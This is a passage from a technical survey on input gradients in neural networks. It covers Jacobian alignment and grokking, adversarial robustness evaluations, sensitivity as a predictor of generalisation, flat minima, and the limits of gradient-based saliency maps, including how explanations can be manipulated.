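*Grokking* is delayed generalisation, in which a network fits its training data early but its accuracy on new data rises only after much more training. Walker and colleagues trained small fully connected networks with and without the penalty, using ten random initialisations per task, and recorded the mean number of epochs until test accuracy passed a threshold.

| Task | Threshold | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
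|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse parity | 90% | 2,000 | 101 |
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 80% | 2,070 | 329 |
| MNIST, squared error | 80% | 7,630 | 1,170 |
| Modular addition | 99% | 265 | 166 |
| XOR with noise | 95%, also under added noise | 148 | 97 |

In the parity task, the network receives 40 bits and classifies whether the sum of the first three is odd. The MNIST networks train on 1,024 digits, with initial weights multiplied by four to lengthen the delay. Two earlier methods for accelerating grokking were less consistent. OrthoGrad reduced the parity task to 242 epochs but never reached the threshold on modular addition, and Grokfast brought no significant gain on any task.

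Only the penalty differs between the last two columns, so it clearly caused the improvement. It is much less clear whether it did so through alignment, because the penalty also shortens the Jacobian. The enlarged initial weights on MNIST had made the Jacobian long, and the penalty may simply undo that.

In *GrokAlign*, an earlier study from the same group, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) called alignment the cause of grokking. In one experiment they used the penalty to hold the Jacobian's Frobenius norm near five instead of minimising it, and the MNIST network failed to generalise. This is good evidence that a large Jacobian norm can block generalisation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of alignment, because the intervention acted on the norm.

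They also measured the cosine between training images and the rows of the Jacobian, which would be 1 or −1 under perfect alignment. For networks trained with squared error, the cosines ranged from −0.64 to 0.71 with the penalty and from −0.17 to 0.27 without it. Test accuracy was similar, at 88.2% with the penalty and 86.8% without it, so these networks can generalise with little alignment. Even the penalised networks were far from the theoretical optimum.

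A transformer learning modular addition was an exception. The penalty made it generalise sooner only when the researchers froze its embeddings, the vectors that represent the numbers. They suggest that the transformer normally learns an algorithm for addition, and that the penalty favours a solution closer to classification.

The XOR task shows how alignment can conflict with generalisation. Each input has 40,000 values. The label depends on the first two, which are 1 or −1, and the rest are noise of size 0.05. The noise accounts for 98% of the input's squared length, so a gradient exactly parallel to the input would consist mostly of memorised noise. A gradient that used only the two informative values would have a cosine of at most 0.14 with the input. On a single affine piece without an offset, the parallel gradient gives a distance of 10.1 and the informative one 1.4. The parallel gradient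 therefore ranks higher under Theorem 2, although it generalises worse.

### Robustness measurements

Walker and colleagues found in 2025 that alignment rose along with robustness on the XOR task, first as the network generalised and again as it became less sensitive to noise. With the penalty, this robustness appeared much sooner. But they tested robustness with random noise, which is far weaker than an adversarial attack.

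They used a proper attack, AutoAttack at 4/255, on convolutional networks without biases, trained on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy improved with the penalty but declined during training with weight decay alone. The centroids also became more aligned. Again, the penalty changed both length and direction, and penalties on the Jacobian were already known to improve robustness.

In *DeepDefense*, Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025) train the gradient's direction more explicitly. They add the term 1 − cos(x, ∇loss) to the training loss, and do the same at later layers with each layer's features in place of x. They argue that if the loss gradient is parallel to the input, a change perpendicular to the input has no first-order effect on the loss, and that changes parallel to the input mostly rescale existing features.

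The argument is incomplete because curvature can still make perpendicular changes harmful, as in the cosine classifiers with zero gradients. DeepDefense also rewards a loss gradient that points towards the input. In a correct, normal-aligned two-class network with cross-entropy loss, the gradient points the opposite way, because scaling up the image raises the margin and so lowers the loss. DeepDefense therefore doesn't directly test normal alignment.

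Lin and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 network aligned in its first three layers with undefended and adversarially trained networks. They used 15 attacks and counted only images that all the networks had classified correctly. The table shows accuracy under some of these attacks, averaged over five runs. APGD is a self-adjusting version of PGD, and its targeted form aims at particular wrong classes.

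| Attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 27.42% | 53.17% | 77.86% |
| PGD | 8.28% | 24.62% | 74.57% |
| APGD | 0.12% | 42.52% | 57.82% |
| Square Attack | 8.13% | 27.90% | 57.25% |
| Targeted APGD | 0.00% | 28.04% | 19.35% |
| AutoAttack | 86.34% | 87.53% | 86.54% |

The AutoAttack figures cannot be right if the attacks had the same size limit, which Lin and colleagues say they did, because AutoAttack includes APGD, and APGD alone reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0.12%. The most informative figure is probably DeepDefense's 19.35% accuracy under targeted APGD, which is worse than that of adversarial training. The drop from 74.57% under PGD suggests gradient masking, since the training objective shapes the gradient that PGD follows. The good result under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, is some evidence against this explanation.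 Lin and colleagues report no attack adapted to the defence, so the network's real robustness could be even lower.

Alignment also transferred poorly to new images. In the first layer, the average cosine was about 0.94 on the training data but 0.54 on the test data.

### Parallel to the input or tangent to the data?

Normal alignment seems to contradict the idea that a good gradient is tangent to the data manifold. If the data lie on a sphere around the origin, as they do when preprocessing scales every image to the same length, the tangent directions at x are those perpendicular to x, so a gradient parallel to x points entirely off the manifold.

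In a ReLU network without biases, the margin equals g·x, where g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the input x. This gradient cannot be tangent to such a sphere at a correctly classified image, because it would then be perpendicular to x and the margin would be zero. Networks with biases do not have this restriction.

A gradient can be both parallel to x and tangent to the data manifold if the dataset includes images at many brightness levels, because dimming a photograph usually gives another plausible photograph. But a classifier whose gradient points only along x would then respond to changes in brightness and to no other variation in the data.

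Walker and colleagues limit their claim to sparse data and accept the manifold picture where training points sample a surface densely. On a sphere, the output of a normal-aligned classifier does not change with small movements along the surface. This does no harm if the training points are isolated, but with dense data the output has to change as the label changes from one point to the next. Their construction also becomes harder to learn as the data get denser. When the cosine between neighbours rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the output weight needed to produce a logit of 1 grows from 20 to 200, and weight decay discourages such large weights.

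To vary the density, they trained a four-layer network on 2,000 MNIST images with increasing amounts of rotation, shifting and Gaussian noise. Alignment fell as the augmentation became stronger. The theory predicts this for rotations and shifts, which fill in the surface around each image. But by their own argument noise should raise alignment, because small noise acts like the Jacobian penalty. The experiment strengthened all three at once, so it cannot separate the two effects. In robustly trained residual networks on a fixed amount of CIFAR-10 data, alignment rose with the size of the network, so whether a dataset counts as sparse depends on the model as well as the data.

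## Sensitivity to the input and accuracy on new data

Drucker and Le Cun penalised input gradients to improve accuracy on new data, not to resist attacks, and the Jacobian penalty of Walker and colleagues shortened grokking. Both results suggest that a network generalises better if small changes to its input have little effect. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on an unusually large number of networks in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*.

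### Thousands of networks compared

Novak and colleagues trained more than 335,000 fully connected networks with different widths, depths, activation functions, optimisers, learning rates and initial weights. Their main CIFAR-10 comparison covers 2,160 networks that reached 100% training accuracy. Each network's generalisation gap is therefore its error rate on new images, and none of the differences in the gap come from differences in training accuracy.

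Their measure of sensitivity is the Frobenius norm of the *softmax Jacobian*, whose rows are the input gradients of the class probabilities rather than the logits. They average it over test images, which requires no labels. Networks with a smaller average norm had a smaller generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 and on the other image datasets they tried. The number of parameters was a poor guide to generalisation, since the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one able to fit the data.

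They also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single choice. Four choices reduced the generalisation gap:

- true labels instead of random ones;
- extra training images made by shifting and mirroring the originals;
- ReLU instead of an activation function that levels off;
- weight updates on small batches instead of the whole dataset.

The Jacobian norm fell along with the gap in each case. These comparisons do not show that lower sensitivity caused the smaller gap, because each choice also changes many other things about the network.

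The norm also depends on where it is measured. In MNIST networks, it dropped sharply near the training images but stayed roughly constant along random paths far from any data. A Lipschitz constant for the whole input space would not reflect this difference. Novak and colleagues warn against extending their findings to tasks such as weather forecasting, where the correct answer may itself be sensitive to small changes in the input.

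The relationship was less clear for individual test images. Images with the largest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones.

### How much of this is confidence?

The input gradient of the correct class's probability p is −p times the loss gradient. With two classes, its length is

p(1 − p) · ‖margin gradient‖

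The size of the softmax Jacobian, like the length of the loss gradient, shrinks when the logits are scaled up. In the two-pixel model, multiplying the logits by ten cuts it from 1.07 to 0.017 without changing any prediction, so the size of the Jacobian alone cannot determine accuracy.

Novak and colleagues derive an approximate version for more classes. They assume that all logit gradients have about the same length at every image and neglect the overlap between the gradients of different logits. The length of the correct class's row at a single image is then roughly proportional to p(1 − p), to within a factor of √2, and depends only on p, the network's confidence in the correct class. This explains the misclassified images with tiny norms, because p(1 − p) is the same for p = 0.001 as for p = 0.999.

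Confidence may also produce part of the correlation across networks. A network that has fitted all its training data has low confidence mainly on unfamiliar images, and it probably misclassifies more of them. The average of p(1 − p) would then rise with the error rate even if every network had logit gradients of the same length. The logit Jacobian, which lacks the factor p(1 − p), predicted test performance less well, which is consistent with this explanation. However, Novak and colleagues report this result only in a footnote, without giving figures.

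Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, found the opposite ranking in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where the correlation with test loss was 0.414 for the logit Jacobian and 0.116 for the softmax Jacobian. Their own measure, the variance of the change in the logits when random noise is added to the images, reached 0.648 and took less than a tenth of the time to compute. They attribute the softmax Jacobian's poor result to confidence, since a network that is confidently wrong has a tiny softmax Jacobian and so appears to generalise well.

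Much of the disagreement may arise because Novak and colleagues predict the error rate, while Forouzesh and colleagues predict the test loss. The test loss depends on the scale of the logits, but the error rate does not. For an image that a network confidently misclassifies, doubling the logits doubles the logit Jacobian and roughly doubles the loss. Logit-based measures therefore have an advantage in predicting test loss that is unrelated to how many images the network gets right. Forouzesh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest rescaling each network's logits so that its confidence matches its accuracy.

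When Forouzesh and colleagues trained well-known architectures on part of CIFAR-10 and averaged over ten runs, the correlation between log sensitivity and log test loss reached 0.97. They explain it by splitting the test loss into a part common to all training runs (the bias) and a part that varies between runs (the variance). If the weights behave like independent random numbers, the variance is roughly proportional to the sensitivity. The explanation also requires negligible bias and noise-free labels. Forouzesh and colleagues call the approximation crude and say that the correlation does not establish a cause.

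Sensitivity measured before training also predicted test loss after training, but only when the initial weights came from a standard normal distribution and training used no regularisation. Such weights make wide networks extremely sensitive from the start. With the usual initialisation, sensitivity starts at the same level whatever the width, so it cannot be used to distinguish networks of different widths.

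### Measuring the boundary or the example

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko avoid the problem of logit scale by measuring the decision boundary directly. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (2026), they sample random points in small cubes around the training images and measure the share that change class after one small fast-gradient-sign step. For a small enough step, this share is roughly proportional to the amount of boundary inside the cubes.

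They varied only the rate of dropout, which switches off random units during training. In convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the amount of boundary between classes near the training images was lowest at, or slightly below, the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. Around points on the boundary itself, however, the amount mostly rose with dropout. The results for fully connected networks varied with the dataset and the optimiser. Confidence also causes some trouble for the one-step attack, which missed nearby boundaries in networks trained far beyond their lowest test loss because many loss gradients rounded to zero.

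Gradient length can describe individual examples as well as the network. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (Ramesh, Roy and colleagues, 2025) averages the length of each training image's loss gradient over all epochs to measure how hard the image is to learn. Images with a short average gradient looked typical of their class and lay near its centre in the network's last hidden layer. Images with a long average gradient looked atypical, lay at the edges among images from other classes, and were easier to attack.

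A large average gradient can mean that the network took a long time to become confident about an image, because the loss gradient shrinks as p approaches 1. It may therefore indicate a difficult or mislabelled image rather than a badly trained network. When Ramesh and colleagues trained only on the easiest images, accuracy under attack was up to 7% higher than with other methods of choosing a subset. But they warn that favouring these images may reduce clean accuracy, so the examples that make a network less sensitive are not necessarily the ones it needs to generalise.

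### A bound from the Jacobian

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, used the Jacobian to bound the generalisation gap. The argument, in outline, for a network that classifies all n training images correctly:

1. Let m be the smallest margin of any training image, and let L be the largest factor by which the logit Jacobian can lengthen a vector anywhere in the input region. As in the certificate of Tsuzuku and colleagues, no change shorter than r = m/(√2 · L) alters the label of a training image.
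2. Divide the input region into N cells, each less than r across, and group images by cell and true class. With C classes there are C·N groups.
3. A new image in the same group as a training image is less than r away from it. The network gives both the same label, which is correct. Errors can therefore occur only in groups that contain no training image.
4. A standard inequality for counts limits the share of new images in such groups. With probability at least 1 − δ,

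gap ≤ √( (2 ln 2 · C·N + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n )

The covering-number assumption gives a bound on N. If the data lie on a sufficiently regular manifold of dimension k, then N is at most (a/r)^k, where the constant a depends on the manifold. Halving the Jacobian doubles r. This divides the bound on N by 2^k and the leading term of the bound on the gap by 2^(k/2).

The exponent k also makes the bound very loose. If the manifold has only ten dimensions and needs five cells along each, there are 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) cells, and so about 98 million groups for ten classes. With 50,000 training images, the bound on the gap is about 52, although the gap cannot exceed 1. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 would take about 13.5 billion images. The bound is also loose because it counts every image in an empty group as an error, and because it depends on the steepest slope anywhere in the region and the smallest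 margin of any training image, so a single outlier can make it much looser.

*Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) proves that networks trained with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant generalise at a rate that does not depend on the number of layers, although the number of images required still grows exponentially with the dimension. These theorems give a reason why low sensitivity should help, but they do not explain the accuracy of any real network.

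### From weight gradients to input gradients

Ordinary training contains no penalty on the input gradient, so it is not obvious why it should produce insensitive networks at all. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, propose an explanation based on *geometric complexity*, the mean squared Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian over the training set:

GC = (1/n) · Σ ‖J(x)‖²

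This equals the sum of the diagonal entries of the average gradient outer product. In the two-pixel model it is 17 + 26 = 43.

The explanation starts from the finite steps of gradient descent. A step of size h does not follow the loss exactly downhill. To a good approximation, it follows the smooth downhill path of a modified loss,

loss + (h/4) · ‖∇θ loss‖²

where θ stands for all the weights. Training thus tends to keep the loss's gradient with respect to the weights short, although nobody added a penalty.

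This weight gradient is the sum of each logit's own weight gradient multiplied by the error in that class's probability. Squaring the sum gives one term per logit and image, plus cross terms between classes and between images. If the cross terms are small or positive, training also tends to keep the logits' weight gradients short. This effect fades as the network fits its data, because the errors in the probabilities go to zero.

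The last step uses the first layer, where the weights multiply the image directly. Let W₁ be the first weight matrix. Changing the image x by δ changes the first layer's sums by W₁δ, and changing the weights by W₁δxᵀ/‖x‖² does exactly the same. So if a logit z responds weakly to changes in the first layer's weights, it must also respond weakly to changes in the image, unless W₁ is large:

‖∇ₓz‖² ≤ ‖W₁‖² · ‖∇₁z‖² / (1 + ‖x‖²)

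Here ∇₁z is the gradient with respect to the first layer's weights and biases, and ‖W₁‖ is the spectral norm of W₁. Dherin and colleagues prove a similar inequality for each later layer, which also involves the slopes of the layers before it, and add up the inequalities for all the layers.

The condition on W₁ is important. In the two-pixel model, the gradient of logit A with respect to its own weights is the image, (0.8, 0.4), whatever the weights are. Doubling the weights doubles the input gradient but leaves this weight gradient unchanged, so keeping the weight gradient short does not shorten the input gradient here. In *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning*, an earlier and shorter version of the argument, Dherin, Munn and Barrett (2021) say that the spectral norms start small but tend to grow during training unless something restrains them. Weight decay would help restrain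 them.

The experiments agree with the predicted direction. ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with higher learning rates or smaller batches had lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy, and all of them reached zero training loss. Geometric complexity also followed *double descent*, in which test loss first rises and then falls again as networks get wider. The theory predicts the effect of the learning rate, but changing the learning rate affects much more than the Jacobian, so the experiments still do not test whether lower geometric complexity causes higher accuracy.

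Results for label noise are mixed. Geometric complexity fell as Dherin and colleagues made more of the training labels wrong, whereas random labels raised the sensitivity measured by Novak and colleagues. The two groups used different Jacobians. Novak and colleagues also considered only networks that had memorised every random label, and a network that fits less of the noise can be much smoother.

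### Flat minima

Ma and Ying (2021) use the same first-layer relation in *The Sobolev Regularization Effect of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, but start from flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the training loss. Many researchers have suspected that flat minima generalise better, and the first-layer relation provides a possible reason.

Take a network with one output f and half the squared error as its loss. At a minimum that fits every training label exactly, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights is the average of ∇θf ∇θfᵀ. The sum of its eigenvalues, tr(H), is then the mean squared length of the weight gradient. If every input has length √d, the first-layer relation gives

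mean of ‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ ‖W₁‖² · tr(H) / d

A flat minimum with first-layer weights of moderate size must therefore have small input gradients at the training points. Gradient descent tends to leave sharp minima, because with learning rate η it can settle only where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at most about 2/η. Ma and Ying combine these facts to argue that stochastic gradient descent favours functions that vary slowly around the training data.

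The inequality constrains the gradient only at the training points. A function can be flat at every data point and still change abruptly nearby, as with the cosine classifiers. A guarantee for new data therefore needs another assumption about the space between the points. The derivation also depends on the squared error, but most classifiers use cross-entropy.

### The cost of fitting noise

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a limit on how smooth a network can be if it fits noisy labels. A function with p parameters that fits n noisy labels in d dimensions must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order

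√(nd / p)

up to logarithmic factors. The theorem has four main conditions:

- The labels contain real noise, and the function's training error is below the noise level. A function that ignores the noise escapes the law.
- The inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*, which means that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average on most inputs. Points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 have this property.
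- The function depends smoothly on its parameters.
- The parameters are not astronomically large.

A counting argument explains the formula. A function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before seeing the data, has a probability of only about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants, of matching the noise in n labels, because its output barely varies from input to input. A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. For one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the formula.

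CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images of dimension d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. The formula gives √3072, or about 55, for a model with as many parameters as images, and 1 for a model with 154 million parameters. Fitting the data smoothly therefore takes about d times as many parameters as the roughly n needed to fit them at all. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the constants are unknown and photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry. If the bound depends on the intrinsic dimension of the images, as it would on a suitably curved manifold, far fewer parameters are needed.

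The Lipschitz constant also depends on the scale of the logits, and for a classifier that outputs only a label, it is not even finite. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace it with *class stability*, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. If a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest error that any classifier in its family could achieve on new data, its class stability is at most of order

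√(p / (nd))

With inputs of length about 1 and p = n, the average distance to the boundary is at most of order 1/√d, similar to what Daniely found for random networks. A large average distance again requires about nd parameters.

The theorem assumes isoperimetric inputs, a large enough training set and some regularity of the decision regions. The family must also be finite, and the logarithm of its size replaces p. Networks with 32-bit weights always meet this condition, because they belong to a finite family whose log size is at most about 22 per weight. The result therefore covers networks with coarsely rounded weights, and transformers whose attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. For infinite families, von Berg and colleagues need a smooth score function and use the ratio of its average size to its Lipschitz constant, which does not change when the score is rescaled.

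They trained fully connected networks of different widths to at least 99% training accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Class stability and test accuracy both rose with width, but ordinary weight norms did not follow the same trend. These results support the predicted direction of the relationship but not its square-root form. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 50%, and the distance to the boundary was estimated with an attack, which can overestimate it but never underestimate it. The theorem also gives only a necessary condition. Extra parameters make a smooth fit possible but do not guarantee that gradient descent finds it.

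### Testing the causal claim

The most direct evidence comes from penalising sensitivity during training. Dherin and colleagues added geometric complexity to the loss of a fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and test accuracy rose in both. They report that Sokolić and colleagues had also improved accuracy with a Jacobian penalty. So reducing sensitivity can improve generalisation, at least on these small images. But in Martnishn's 960 runs, an ordinary squared gradient penalty raised average accuracy by only 0.09 points.

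Lower sensitivity is not always better. A classifier that gives every image the same logits has a Jacobian of zero everywhere. With ten equally common classes, it is right 10% of the time on both training and new images, so its generalisation gap is also zero. This is consistent with the bounds, which limit the gap but not the accuracy on the training data.

Finlay and colleagues require a regulariser R to be zero for constant functions and positive for all others. If the penalty has weight λ, the function that minimises loss + λR has a training loss at most λR₀ above the lowest possible, where R₀ is the value of R for a function with that lowest loss. This holds because the minimiser's value of loss + λR can be no higher than that function's. A small λ therefore reduces accuracy on the training data only slightly, while a very large one pushes the solution towards a constant.

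Robust networks can be less sensitive to their input than is best for accuracy on new data. The gradient norm penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues lowered the clean accuracy of their Swin-B by about six points, and Srinivas and colleagues saw a steeper drop under excessive robustness. This may be because some features that improve accuracy are also easy to attack. The correlation found by Novak and colleagues does not conflict with these results, because they compared only networks that fitted the training data perfectly. Without that restriction, the test loss of Dherin and colleagues' ResNets fell and then rose as geometric complexity increased.

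The link through flat minima has a different weakness. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, construct minima that are as flat as one likes and still overfit. They place n training points at equal intervals between −1 and 1 and give them arbitrary labels of 1 or −1. The network's score is γ times the label at each point and almost a straight line in between. The largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian is then at most of order

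(n²γ + 1) · e^(−γ)

which goes to zero as γ grows.

With 100 points and γ = 20, the score has a slope of 1,980 between neighbours with opposite labels. Raising γ to 30 increases this slope by half but divides the bound on the eigenvalue by about 15,000. The bound falls because the second derivative of the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) with respect to the score is p(1 − p). When the network assigns a probability close to 1 to every training label, this factor is close to zero and flattens the loss, however steep the function is. The squared error has no such factor, and earlier work found that, under that loss, functions of this kind that fit noisy labels exactly must lie at sharp minima.

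The softmax measure does better than flatness here when averaged over new points. Between two neighbours with opposite labels, the probability changes from almost 0 to almost 1 over a distance of 2/99, so its average slope is about 50 whatever γ is. Novak and colleagues' average would still detect the overfitting, although fewer points contribute to it as γ grows.

Qiao and Wang also prove that flatness helps where the network remains uncertain, and that networks with bounded weights cannot overfit in this way. Their theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer and a one-dimensional input, and they do not show that gradient descent reaches the bad minima. But the example refutes the claim that flatness alone guarantees generalisation under the logistic loss.

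Experiments that impose flatness have their own difficulty, since they need a quantity that training can control. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examines one that other researchers had used as a training penalty, to test whether flatness affects generalisation during grokking. It is

‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · (1 − ‖p‖²)

where W is the last weight matrix, h is the vector of features that enters it and p is now the vector of class probabilities. Adding the same vector to every row of W adds the same number to every logit, which changes no probability, yet it can make this quantity arbitrarily large.

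In 45 paired tests, Opazo took two versions of a network that made identical predictions but differed by a vector added to every row of W, and trained each for one step with the penalty. When the vector was large, their predictions diverged unless the penalty first subtracted the average row from W. In long CIFAR-10 runs, the original penalty substantially suppressed generalisation, and the effect was reversible. However, this does not show that flatness was responsible, because the penalty also acts on a part of the weights that does not affect the network's function.

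Others had turned the same quantity into a robustness certificate, which fails for a different reason. The certificate assumes that each example's loss has zero slope at a minimum of the average loss, but the slopes only need to cancel across examples. In Opazo's counterexample, three training examples share the input 1, but one has a different label. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss of either of the two examples with matching labels by over 210 times the certified amount.

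Geometric complexity also counts changes shared by all the logits, which don't affect the probabilities. In the two-pixel model, the average of the two logit gradients is (2.5, 3), and it accounts for 30.5 of the total of 43. Only the remaining 12.5, half the squared length of the margin gradient, reflects changes that affect the probabilities. Subtracting the average logit from every logit before measuring would remove the shared part, but the result would still grow a hundredfold if all the logits were multiplied by ten.

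## What one input's gradient says about the features used

People usually read the bright pixels of a saliency map as the ones the network relied on. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, state the assumption behind this reading, which is that input values with larger gradient magnitudes matter more to the prediction. The gradient is usually that of the predicted class's logit. A logit can be sensitive to a pixel even if that pixel contributes little to its value. Using a single logit also causes a conceptual problem, separate from any experimental result.

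### Shifting every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function q(x) to every logit adds ∇q to every logit gradient without changing any probability. Since q is arbitrary, the logit gradient used for a saliency map can take any value.

In the two-pixel model, the gradient of class A's logit is (4, 1), so a saliency map would show the first pixel as four times as important as the second. The table shows the effect of adding q(x) = −4x₁ + 3x₂ to both logits.

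| At the image (0.8, 0.4) | Original | With q added |
|---|---|---|
| Logits of A and B | 3.6, 2.8 | 1.6, 0.8 |
| Logit gradient of A | (4, 1) | (0, 4) |
| Logit gradient of B | (1, 5) | (−3, 8) |
| Margin gradient | (3, −4) | (3, −4) |
| Probability of A | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Loss gradient | (−0.93, 1.24) | (−0.93, 1.24) |

The new map for A gives the first pixel no importance, although the two classifiers assign the same probabilities to every possible image. The gradients of the margin, the probabilities and the loss do not have this problem because q cancels out of them. In the loss gradient, for example, q contributes −∇q + Σ_j p_j ∇q, which is zero because the probabilities sum to one.

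Even these gradients can change a lot while the outputs hardly change. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, high-frequency term, ε·sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but a derivative can change by as much as 10. They also note that confidently classified images have tiny loss gradients, which a small disturbance can easily dominate.

### Changing the function away from the data

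*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) shows that one can also change the margin gradient without altering any output on the data. In its simplest example, a bank scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The gradient of the score is (0.9, 0.1), which reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. The quantity 0.4 × income − taxes is therefore zero for every real applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The gradient becomes (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and gender now seems negligible.

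Their general theorem covers data on a curved manifold of dimension k in a space of dimension d. For any classifier and any target map, another classifier exists that has the same outputs on the manifold and a gradient that matches the target in every direction perpendicular to it. If no entry of the gradient or the target exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, the mean squared difference between them is at most k/d. For photographs with 150,528 values and an intrinsic dimension of 40, this bound is less than 0.0003.

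To test this in practice, Anders and colleagues trained copies of image classifiers to give the same outputs as the originals but produce gradient maps showing the number 42. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 means identical. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

This manipulation cannot change the component of the gradient tangent to the data manifold, because that component depends only on the outputs along the manifold. In the loan example, projecting out the direction (0, 0.4, −1) gives about (0.90, 0.09, 0.03) for both classifiers, so gender is again the largest entry. For images, the projection requires estimating the tangent space, which can introduce errors. On CIFAR-10, this took about 48 hours on four graphics cards.

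Manipulation on this scale also makes the classifier extremely fragile off the manifold, since changing the tax figure by 0.001 without changing income shifts the bank's score by 1. A robust network cannot have a perpendicular gradient this large, but a standard network can. The frozen weights of Melamed and colleagues show that ordinary training can leave the perpendicular component to chance, even without deliberate manipulation.

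### The density model inside a classifier

Since the training loss does not determine the logit gradients, it is puzzling that saliency maps of ordinary networks locate objects at all. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest an explanation that treats each logit as the logarithm of a probability density, up to a constant:

p(x, i) = exp(z_i(x)) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives back the softmax formula, so any classifier can be read as a density model, although it was not trained as one. If the classes are equally common, the gradient of log p(x | i) equals the logit gradient of class i.

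Adding the function q to every logit changes the probability the implicit model assigns to each image, but not how that probability is divided among the classes, which is all that cross-entropy training constrains.

Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that logit gradients are structured and informative to the extent that the implicit density matches the real distribution of images. To test this, they used *score matching*, which trains the gradient of a model's log-density to match that of the data. The true density is unknown, but integration by parts turns the average squared difference between the two gradients into an expression that doesn't contain it, apart from a constant:

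E[ tr(∇²z_i(x)) + ½‖∇z_i(x)‖² ]

The first term is the sum of the logit's second derivatives with respect to each input value. Minimising the whole expression tends to place training images at peaks of their own class's logit. Srinivas and Fleuret added small random noise v with standard deviation σ to the input and estimated the first term from the average change in the logit, as (2/σ²)·E[z_i(x + v) − z_i(x)]. This estimate needs one more forward pass and no second derivatives. They also needed a small penalty on the square of the first term to stop it from falling without limit.

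For comparison, they trained one network with a gradient norm penalty and another with "anti-score-matching", which increases the second-derivative term up to a threshold. They then started from random inputs and used gradient ascent to increase each class's logit. The last column shows how often a separately trained network assigned the result to the intended class. All the networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100.

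| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient norm penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |

The gradient maps followed a similar pattern, resembling the images most with score matching and the gradient norm penalty and looking noisiest with anti-score-matching. So the intervention changed the gradients in the predicted direction. But it does not isolate the effect of the density. The score-matching objective also contains a squared gradient norm, and the plain penalty did better than score matching in the last column, so smoothness could explain both results. The ordinary network also gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, so a good implicit density is unlikely to be the source of any structure in its gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open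 why ordinary training would produce such a density.

Another of their experiments raises doubts about a common test of saliency maps. They set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's mean value and measured how well the ordinary network still classified the image. Gradients from the score-matched and penalised networks identified unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. A map can therefore do well on this test because it contains information about the images, even if it comes from a different network.

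### Keeping the top or bottom pixels

Shah and colleagues test their assumption on real images with a method called DiffROAR, which extends an earlier "remove and retrain" test. It has four steps:

1. Train a network and compute the gradient of the predicted class's logit at every training and test image.
2. Rank the pixels of each image by gradient magnitude.
3. Make two new versions of the dataset, one that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image and one that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
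4. Train a new network of the same architecture on each version, and subtract the test accuracy for the bottom pixels from the test accuracy for the top pixels.

A positive score supports the assumption, a random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients are more useful than those with the largest. The new networks are necessary because a network that has only seen complete images may fail on mostly black ones only because they are unfamiliar.

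| Data and network | Standard model | Adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, fully connected | Positive for every k below 100% | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | No better than random for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10, ResNet-18 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |

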